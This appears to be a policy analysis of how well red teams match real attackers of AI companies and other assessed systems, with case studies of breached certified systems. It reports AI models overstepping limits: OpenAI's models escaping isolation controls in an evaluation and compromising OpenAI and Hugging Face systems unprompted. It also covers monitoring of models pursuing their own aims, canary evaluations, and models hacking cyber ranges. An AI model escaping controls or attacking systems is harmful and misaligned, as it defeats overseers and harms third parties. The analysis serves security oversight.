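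On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The announcement does not name the attackers that these safeguards should stop. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, but they were to examine what the model could do, not whether somebody could steal it.

By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Part of the background was an attack by OpenAI's own models during internal security evaluations with some safeguards reduced. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had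 told the models to target Hugging Face. The attack is direct evidence that some of OpenAI's internal controls failed against an attacker already inside its systems, although it was not a planned test of the company's defences.

### Better standards for jailbreaks than for theft

Both companies have thought harder about how strong a red team should be when the danger is misuse of a model. Anthropic runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and one of its goals is an internal team that is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined. This standard can be checked, because Anthropic can count what each side finds. But the comparison leaves out attackers who keep their discoveries to themselves, and these may include some of the most capable.

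OpenAI suggests measuring jailbreak testers' success relative to the resources they used, which resembles how Common Criteria evaluators score an attack's difficulty. It also describes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simpler versions of OpenAI's security controls. If the model fails against the simpler versions, that is some evidence that it would fail against the real controls.

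OpenAI lists these methods as examples of possible assessments, so they are not firm commitments. They also concern misuse by customers or misbehaviour by a model. Neither company's policy sets a comparable standard for a team that tries to steal weights. This may be partly because theft tests are harder and riskier to run. A tester can try thousands of jailbreaks in a week without harming anything, while a serious attempt at theft involves live systems, the company's staff and possibly its buildings.

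### What the EU's code adds

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety frameworks based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter (METR, 2025). METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code, and does not consider the template sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

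According to METR, the August 2025 version of the template requires companies to design their protections with threat actors in mind, encrypt the weights of unreleased models, limit unmonitored access by staff, and take measures against insider threats. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

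An auditor could confirm most of this by inspection, but not whether the measures would together defeat a determined employee.

CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a California AI transparency law. The new framework covers security risk management, incident response and the use of outside experts, but OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

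### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal gives the source as two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal mentions no reply from OpenAI.

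If Anthropic is right about the access, the reviewers did not run the inside-access tests that RAND requires at SL3. They may have judged the companies by interviews or documents. Such a review could miss good defences that a company keeps secret, or weaknesses that only an attack would reveal, so the true level could be higher or lower than reported. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 therefore deserves little weight.

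There is better evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably keep out a capable state. Anthropic conceded this about itself in August, despite its interest in appearing secure. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The evidence about OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

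Rosen thinks the companies should isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) warns that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

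Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. This would especially help with red teams, because a company that relies on published incidents has little basis for judging whether its testers are comparable to a state's attackers.

### What outsiders can find out about the testers

The table compares what is public about each company's security testing with what is known of the December reviews. The first two columns cover Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework and August 2026 announcement:

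| | Anthropic | OpenAI | December 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Non-state attackers, without sophisticated insiders | "External and internal adversaries" | RAND's scale of five levels |
| Who tests for theft | Not stated | A red team and third-party auditors, neither of them named | RAND, according to Anthropic |
| How long | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
| With what access | Not stated | Not stated | None to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Anthropic |
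| Tier the testers had to match | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
| Who reviews the result | Outside reviewers of risk reports, in some cases | OpenAI's leadership | Not reported |

Neither company's policy reports a test in which a team tried to steal its weights. Such teams may exist and may be excellent, but outsiders couldn't tell from these documents whether a team matched OC3 or was just two junior testers working for two weeks.

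Two known break-ins show weaknesses whether or not the attackers matched a named threat actor, because they succeeded. In September 2026, three researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). A month later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that red teamers had reached Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software.

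The Slack break-in may be more worrying for secret training techniques than for model weights. Employees may well discuss those techniques in messages, but an attacker who enters a messaging system is still far from copying a model. The break-in also involved a familiar weakness, since Anthropic recommends central controls on third-party applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft.

### The dispute over disclosure

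Companies have good reasons to keep some results secret. An account of how a red team reached a sensitive server is useful to criminals until the company has fixed every weakness the team used, and some fixes, such as a more secure building, can take years. Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for removing material from its risk reports, along with legal duties, privacy and trade secrets. Describing a test's limits could also help an attacker. For example, if a company reveals that its testers never tried to bribe anyone, a foreign agency learns that the company has not tested its defenses against bribery.

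An outsider who hears only that a red team failed has almost no way to tell whether the system is strong or the team was weak. The company also decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it benefits if a poor result stays hidden. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy, which allows for reports so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

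The two sides are partly arguing about different information. To judge a match, a reader needs to know roughly how many testers there were, how long they had, where they started and which attacker they represented. Most of these details are much less useful to an attacker than a list of unfixed weaknesses. CISA publishes some of these details without naming the organisations it tested. Anonymity would protect an AI company less, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one was tested.

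### Confidential review with a public verdict

A company can instead show everything to a reviewer who publishes an opinion. Anthropic has set out this procedure for its risk reports, which appear every three to six months and cover security along with other safeguards. Outside reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree. They also judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did, and whether any of the withheld material matters to their disagreements.

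The reviewers may criticise Anthropic publicly but may not reveal confidential details. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved must have no close personal ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. This rule protects the reviewers' independence, but it could exclude a specialist firm that tests only AI developers and knows their systems best. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewers.

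In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The review did not cover the theft of weights, but a reviewer with similar access could tell the public whether a red team was a fair substitute for the attacker it imitated, without revealing how the team got in.

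The procedure does not fully cover security. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the Trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers need expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but the policy does not require experience with red teams or intelligence services. Anthropic may, however, give different sections to different specialists.

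Anthropic also shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously. About once a year it commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own main procedures. Like the attestation a European bank receives, this check confirms that the company took the required steps but does not measure how well its defences would work against a particular attacker.

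## How AI models change the strength of each class of attacker

RAND's tiers describe an attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. AI models now let the same people do much more in a week, so these numbers are no longer a good guide to an attacker's strength. A red team that matched an attacker at one time may therefore not match it later. Suppose a testing firm and a criminal gang each had ten equally skilled people in 2025. If the gang has since handed much of its work to AI models and the firm's clients forbid the firm to do so, the two no longer match, even though they still have the same number of people.

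### Three researchers and a newer model

In September 2026, it became public that Hacktron, a small security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The work began on 23 July, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Three researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to combine a weakness in another company's software with one in OpenAI's own systems. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by Hacktron's account, they went from first discovery to OpenAI's private code repository in less than 72 hours. The researchers avoided looking at anything sensitive and submitted a harmless change to prove they had got in. OpenAI fixed its own flaw about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500 under its bug bounty programme, though it did not cover tests of the other company's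 software.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Hacktron's researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found a flaw but could not produce a reliable exploit for it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to get a working exploit overnight. The people and the flaw were the same, so the newer model probably explains most of the difference, although the researchers' earlier work must have helped. In RAND's study of zero-days, with data up to 2016, researchers typically needed 22 days to write an exploit.

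The operation was also cheap. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of less than $3,000 for the use of AI models. That excludes the researchers' pay, but the work took three people only three days. The operation's time and AI spending would fit within OC2, which covers one professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.

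People disagree about how much credit Claude deserves for the OpenAI break-in. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, points out that people chose the target and found the weak points, that a fix for the first flaw already existed, and that a competent security programme should have prevented the break-in. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, doubted that OpenAI had been careless. According to *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the story, he told TechCrunch that anyone could break into a company like OpenAI with tools costing $200 a month.

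Fredrikson's "anyone" is broader than the evidence supports, because all three researchers were professionals. Trent's criticism explains why a vulnerability existed, but not why the team could build a reliable exploit with one model and not with its predecessor. Nobody knows how long the same people would have needed without a model.

### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude for espionage. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an overview of AI hacking abilities, calls this the first documented large-scale campaign of its kind and reports that the group automated 80% to 90% of its operations.

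If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, each person can in principle run five to ten times as much of it. The ten criminals of OC3 could then do the work of 50 to 100 people, and OC4 has 100 people. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the model's work is as good as a person's and that nobody has to spend time checking it. Even then, the criminals would lack a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications.

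The true percentage may have been lower, because Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude but not necessarily what its members did by other means. There have been other cases. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting to stealing data.

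### The dispute over Mythos and classified systems

That same month, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a much more dramatic claim from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Warner said Rudd had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Economist printed the remark, and a version in which an AI had hacked the NSA spread on social media. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces that version to Warner's conversation with Rudd.

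According to *The Mythos NSA Story Is Amazing*, Shashank Joshi, the journalist who reported the remark, stood by the quotation but thought it would be a mistake to read it literally. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports US officials' explanation that Mythos had found flaws quickly in a controlled exercise and had not exploited them. Sceptics complained about the lack of detail and questioned Rudd's technical expertise, but Tom's Hardware found a minority who argued that observers underestimate how fast AI is improving. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) takes a middle position, and its experts still advise organisations to isolate their systems better and improve detection now.

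The officials' version is more credible because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, though officials have reasons to play down a weakness in classified systems. The difference between the two versions is large, because an attacker that can find a flaw but not reliably exploit it, like Hacktron's older model, has not yet got in. The public accounts leave out where Mythos started, what access it had and whether anyone was defending the systems. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which class of attacker the exercise resembled.

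### Measuring what models can do alone

Incidents are a poor measure of progress because their targets differ so much. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, instead gives successive models a set of hacking tasks and compares the models with human experts. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take an expert. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours would succeed at about four in five tasks that take an expert two hours.

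In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done much better than even the faster trend predicted. The two estimates have very different implications for an old test:

| Time since the test | Growth in horizon, doubling every 8 months | Growth in horizon, doubling every 4.7 months |
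|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks (shortest active test of an EU bank) | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years (longest normal gap between such tests) | 23 times | About 200 times |

The institute warns that its curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction, so the bottom row mainly shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. A horizon 200 times longer would not make an attacker 200 times more likely to get in. The tasks are narrow, and the February estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but real attackers can use more.

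Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can link many steps together, as a real attack requires. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

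GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

Five hours and $50 are well within the limits of OC1, the tier for amateurs. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which an amateur using the public version can't do. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The absence of a security team matters because the water utility that CISA tested isolated the first compromised computers within 20 minutes. It doesn't explain the difference between the models, though, since GPT-5.6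 Sol didn't face defenders either.

Experts also disagree about whether progress has been steady or sudden. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI companies, argued in June that the latest models were on a long-standing trend. One of his examples is a software engineering benchmark on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%, which he considers only slightly above the trend. However, near the top of a scale, a small rise in score can hide a large improvement. Mythos failed 7% of the tasks, about a third as many as the earlier models did. The AI Security Institute had seen the Zero Energy results when it described a "rapid advance" since April.

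If AI models improve steadily, an organisation can schedule repeat tests at regular intervals, but if they improve in jumps, a single release could make last month's result out of date.

### Which attackers gain most

A model gives an amateur skills that a state agency already has. Meserole describes relatively unsophisticated criminals who make money with AI, for instance by using a model to write ransomware and then selling it. He expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to suffer most, because many were not worth a skilled attacker's time until automation reduced the effort of attacking them. A test based on the criminals of a few years ago may therefore be particularly misleading for these operators.

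AI models help states mainly by letting the same staff run more operations at once. States may also get models that nobody else has. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for particular operations. If a rival state has a similar arrangement with one of its own AI companies, a private red team could not buy the adapted model, just as it could not buy the state's stock of zero-days.

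AI models help an attacker much less with planting an employee or breaking into a building than with attacking software, and a team that lacked a state's human agents in 2024 still lacks them. AI therefore narrows the gap between the tiers more in software attacks than in other kinds.

Nobody has published measurements of how much AI models have helped each tier of attacker. The institute's ranges test a model working alone, whereas most attackers combine models with people. Meserole recommends "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves human operators' performance. Such a study could compare amateurs with professionals and would be much better evidence about the tiers than another range test.

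### When testers and attackers have different models

Red teams can use AI too, and a good model could let a small team do much more in its 12 weeks at a bank. This brings the team closer in strength to the attacker it imitates only if the team gains more from AI than the attacker does.

Testers may well have a better model than the attackers they imitate. Meserole mentions Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give trusted defenders access to advanced hacking abilities. A testing firm admitted to such a programme could have a stronger model than a criminal gang limited to public ones.

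A firm outside these programmes may be worse off than the gang, because public models often refuse work that resembles an attack. Hugging Face's security staff ran into this problem after OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they tried to analyse the attack logs with Claude models, but the requests were blocked because the logs contained live attack commands. The company used a Chinese model instead, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

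Criminals can also download open models. Meserole warns that some developers train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which can copy the abilities without the safeguards. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that one open model was 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, that many other models, including open ones, will soon reach abilities comparable to those of its own models.

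A lag like this can make a match last longer. If testers using the best restricted model fail to get in, that is some evidence that criminals with an equally good open model will also fail half a year later. But the half-year lag is a single estimate for one model, and the argument doesn't apply to a state with its own leading AI company.

Even with equal models, a red team and an attacker would have different budgets and rules. At $50 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost an attacker $50,000, a small part of an OC3 budget. A red team testing a bank's live systems can't make nearly that many attempts, because each one might disrupt a service, and someone has to make sure the model stays within the agreed scope. The bank may also refuse to let testers send its internal data to an AI company.

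### How long a match stays valid

No testing scheme appears to set an expiry date for a match. RAND's 2026 study reprinted the 2024 tiers unchanged, and nobody seems to have published a proposal to revise them for AI. The closest thing to a call for retesting came after the Zero Energy result, when the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

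Smart-card certification updates old results more systematically, by lowering an attack's score once others could know the method. But it does this for one known attack at a time. A better model may make hundreds of attacks easier at once, including some that no evaluator has scored.

A successful attack remains good evidence until the organisation fixes the weakness, but a failed one becomes weaker evidence as attackers improve, possibly quickly. For example, the AI agents that Balassone and colleagues used in an unsuccessful attack on a military network ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one that failed to give Hacktron a reliable exploit. Those results are now weak evidence about an attacker with a current model.

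The system under test also changes, sometimes for the better. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that the abilities that help attackers also give defenders new ways to find and fix weaknesses, provided they act now. Brockman is OpenAI's president and has an interest in that conclusion, but Mythos has found flaws in government systems for their owner. An organisation that has fixed many flaws since its last test may be safer than the old result suggests, even against stronger attackers.

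Anyone relying on an old red-team result needs to know which AI models the testers used and under what restrictions, and which models the attacker could use today. However, a European bank's attestation has no field for the testers' tools.

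## Assessed systems that later fell

When somebody breaks a system that an assessor had approved, outsiders get a rare chance to compare the assessment with what happened. Five such cases have official or first-hand accounts. They concern a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, two flaws in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, Microsoft's email service, and a research network at MITRE, which also publishes emulation plans. The public record of these cases includes no red team that imitated a named threat actor and failed to get in. Organisations usually keep such results confidential, so the cases mostly involve certificates and compliance reviews and are only indirect evidence about red teams.

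### Four causes

A system can fall after a good assessment for four main reasons:

| Cause | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker exceeded the assumed class | The real attacker had more resources, knowledge or persistence than the assessment allowed for | A stronger team, or a more modest claim |
| The assessment left out the route | The attacker used a way in that the assessors did not or could not examine | A wider scope |
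| The assessors missed a flaw | They examined the right part of the system and overlooked the problem | Better methods, or a second team |
| The system changed | The weakness appeared after the assessment | Another assessment |

Only the first cause is strictly a failure to match the attacker, because a match concerns the capabilities of the team and the attacker. If a contract bars testers from a supplier's network and the attacker comes in through it, the testers may have been just as capable as the attacker. If the owner installs a faulty server a month after the test, even the best team could not have found the fault.

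Missed flaws are harder to classify. Two equally good teams can search the same system and find different flaws, so a single miss does not prove that the assessors were weaker than the attacker. But if assessors keep missing flaws that attackers of the stated class can find, it is hard to believe they match that class.

### Two flaws in certified chips

Infineon's security chips store secret keys in products such as identity cards and login devices. Laboratories had certified many of these chips under the Common Criteria, which scores the effort an attack needs. The certificates therefore described the attacker by a level of attack potential rather than as a named group.

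Nemec, Sys and colleagues described the first flaw, which became known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The keys that Infineon's software generated for RSA, a widely used encryption method, were far too predictable. In *Breaking the Estonian ID* (2025), Svenda describes how he and his colleagues had collected more than 60 million new keys from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. Each product left slight statistical traces in its keys, and Infineon's left a much stronger pattern than the rest.

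Svenda estimates that breaking a properly random 2,048-bit key would take more than six quadrillion years of processor time, while breaking an Infineon key of the same length would take about 140 years. An attacker could divide the work among 1,000 processors and finish in about 51 days. The attacker wouldn't need physical access to the card, because the calculation uses only the public half of the key.

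Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. These included 800,000 Estonian identity cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). In theory, an attacker could have signed documents in a cardholder's name. The discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, notes that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under Common Criteria and in others certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic products.

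Ansper (2017) explained how such a flaw could get through certification by noting that a certificate does not establish that a product is secure against all known and unknown threats. That is correct, but it does not explain why this flaw was missed. Common Criteria evaluators check the implementation of a cryptographic algorithm but not the algorithm itself. RSA was sound, but Infineon's method of choosing the prime numbers for its keys was not. An evaluator could have treated that method as part of the algorithm and so outside the remit, which would make ROCA an omitted route, or as part of the implementation and so inside the remit, which would make it a missed flaw.

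Svenda also blames secrecy, since manufacturers keep as much of a chip's design private as they can, partly because of certification requirements. This secrecy helps explain why outsiders took at least five years to notice the problem. It is a poor excuse for the evaluators, who can see design information that Svenda's group lacked.

The second flaw lasted longer. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that someone who has an affected login device for a few minutes can measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, work out the secret key and copy the device. Roche, who works for the French security laboratory NinjaLab, estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years, during which they passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

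If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was about 1.7% (0.95^80). Either the chance of finding it was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations shared a blind spot. A shared blind spot is plausible because many of the evaluations renewed earlier certificates, as many as seven for one group of chips, and they concerned the same manufacturer's software. A laboratory that knew its predecessors had approved the code may have had little reason to start again.

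Roche's resources were modest. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, roughly the limit for standard equipment under the European smart-card guidance. He practised on a cheap card that had a similar chip and let him load keys he already knew. Evaluators can get comparable samples from the developer, so they probably had at least as much help.

Roche had more time than evaluators usually do. He began the project in early 2022, had abandoned it by the summer of 2023, and returned to it in early 2024. ENISA estimates that evaluators seldom spend more than three months on a product. Part of the explanation may therefore be that Roche was more persistent than the attacker the certificates assumed, which would put EUCLEAK under the first cause as well. The long breaks make it hard to tell how many months of work the attack took.

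The German information security office, BSI, issued most of the certificates. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. This suggests that an attacker of the certified class could have carried out the attack, but it isn't conclusive, because an attack is rated as easier once others could know the method. EUCLEAK could therefore have been too difficult for the stated attacker in 2023 and easy enough a year or two later.

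The practical danger was smaller than with ROCA because an attacker needs physical access to the device. Roche still recommends using an affected login device rather than none, since it protects against phishing. BSI told heise online for *Yubikey cloning attack* that official German documents do not use the affected combination of chip and software. BSI (2026) has since certified one of the chip families on Roche's list at AVA_VAN.5 again. That is reasonable if Infineon's update works, but readers have no obvious way to tell whether the new evaluation was better at finding unknown flaws than the earlier ones.

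### An accredited certificate authority

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, one of the companies that web browsers rely on to vouch for the identity of websites. It had government accreditation to issue certificates for Dutch public services, and the telecommunications regulator OPTA had registered it to issue electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. Neither status appears to have been granted with a particular attacker in mind.

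In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) at the security company Fox-IT reconstructed the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the section containing the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators found 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

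The intruder may have issued more false certificates. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They warned that the absence of suspicious entries did not show that nothing had happened.

DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a highly secured room and had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall had many exceptions that let traffic pass between segments. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* lists basic failings from Fox-IT's interim report, including weak passwords, unpatched software and some servers with no anti-virus protection. A competent penetration tester should find problems like these in a few days.

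The intruder doesn't seem to have been exceptionally careful either. They once connected without hiding their internet address, which was in Iran, and they left a signature that investigators had also seen after a breach at another certificate company, Comodo. They took 23 days to get from the first break-in to the first false certificate. This makes it unlikely that DigiNotar fell because its attacker was stronger than anyone could have expected.

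It is less clear whether the assessors missed the weaknesses or never looked at that part of the network, because Fox-IT investigated the intrusion, not the accreditation. Some of the problems may also have appeared after the assessment, since every fix that an owner fails to install leaves a known hole in the software. DigiNotar's automatic check of issued certificates against its own records had also stopped working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, it revealed the false certificates.

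### A stolen key at Microsoft

Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft's Office 365, had US government authorisation through FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks cloud services against requirements based on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Microsoft announced that an accredited company, Dynamic Research Corporation, had tested Office 365, and that the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services had authorised it at the Moderate level. A FedRAMP level reflects how much harm a breach could do, not which attackers the service can keep out.

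In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, began reading the email of senior US officials. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government officials and private experts. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user's identity. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open company and government accounts too.

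The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Several of its findings concern changes after the original authorisation. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It replaced keys in the consumer system by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still in use. Also in 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought.

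FedRAMP includes continuous monitoring, so later reviews could in principle have caught some of this. But the Board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so an assessor could have checked every requirement and still approved Microsoft's practices. The key also belonged to a consumer system Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier, and someone assessing a service for government agencies may have had no reason to examine it. The case therefore fits two causes well: an omitted route and a system that changed.

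It may also fit the first cause. The FBI and CISA considered the attackers highly sophisticated, and nobody knows how they got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption, but lacked the logs to determine which was right. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The theft may have taken extraordinary skill, or Microsoft may have left the key somewhere it should not have been.

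Even so, Microsoft had good reason to expect this kind of attacker. Google linked Storm-0558 to the group behind both a 2009 attack on Google and other companies and the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. A red team that based its plan on this history would have tried to steal signing keys. According to the Board, the other major cloud providers had redesigned their login systems to deal with the threat. That comparison relies on what companies such as Google, Amazon and Oracle said about their own security in briefings, and as Microsoft's competitors they had an interest in looking better prepared.

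### Zero-days at MITRE

MITRE's case is the best candidate for an attacker that exceeded what the defenders had prepared for. In April 2024, MITRE disclosed that a Chinese state group had broken into NERVE, its unclassified network for joint research. MITRE found that the attackers had used two zero-days in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product, to bypass MITRE's multi-factor authentication. They had access for about three months, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE Reveals Ivanti Breach By Nation State Actor* reports no sign that they reached MITRE's core network or its partners' systems.

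Dark Reading counted eight techniques from MITRE's own ATT&CK catalogue in the attack, so the attackers' behaviour was largely familiar. They stood out because they could exploit two previously unknown flaws in a product that MITRE used.

MITRE's closing statement mentions neither an earlier assessment nor an attacker that NERVE was supposed to withstand. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the attackers were more capable than NERVE's defenses assumed. The zero-days explain how the attackers got in but not why they stayed so long, especially as other attackers were soon using the same flaws widely. An "assume breach" test could have examined this without any zero-days.

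### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the five cases. The causes are judgements from the public evidence, and only some of them are official findings:

| Case | Assessment | Stated attacker | Who broke the system | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Dutch government accreditation and registration with OPTA | None known | An intruder, probably in Iran | Missed flaws or an omitted route; perhaps later neglect |
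| Infineon, ROCA, 2017 | Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates | A level of attack potential (Common Criteria) | University researchers | A missed flaw or an omitted route |
| Infineon, EUCLEAK, 2024 | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | Moderate or high attack potential | A security laboratory | A missed flaw; perhaps a more persistent attacker than assumed |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level | None | Storm-0558, linked to China | An omitted route and later changes; perhaps an exceptional attacker |
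| MITRE's NERVE, 2024 | None mentioned | None mentioned | A Chinese state group | Perhaps an attacker stronger than expected |

The first cause is possible in three cases but has not been proven in any. To prove it, an investigator would need to know which attacker the assessors had in mind and what the real attacker could do, and only the chip certificates specified an attacker.

Two events from 2026 come close to being comparable cases. Hacktron broke into live systems at OpenAI, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an earlier red-team result to compare with the break-in. The other event is a dispute about an assessment, with no breach to compare it with. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, despite years of concern about its security. In late 2024 the government's reviewers wrote that poor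 documentation had left them with a "lack of confidence" in judging the system as a whole. ProPublica also noted that the companies that assess cloud services for FedRAMP work for the providers they assess, as Common Criteria laboratories do.

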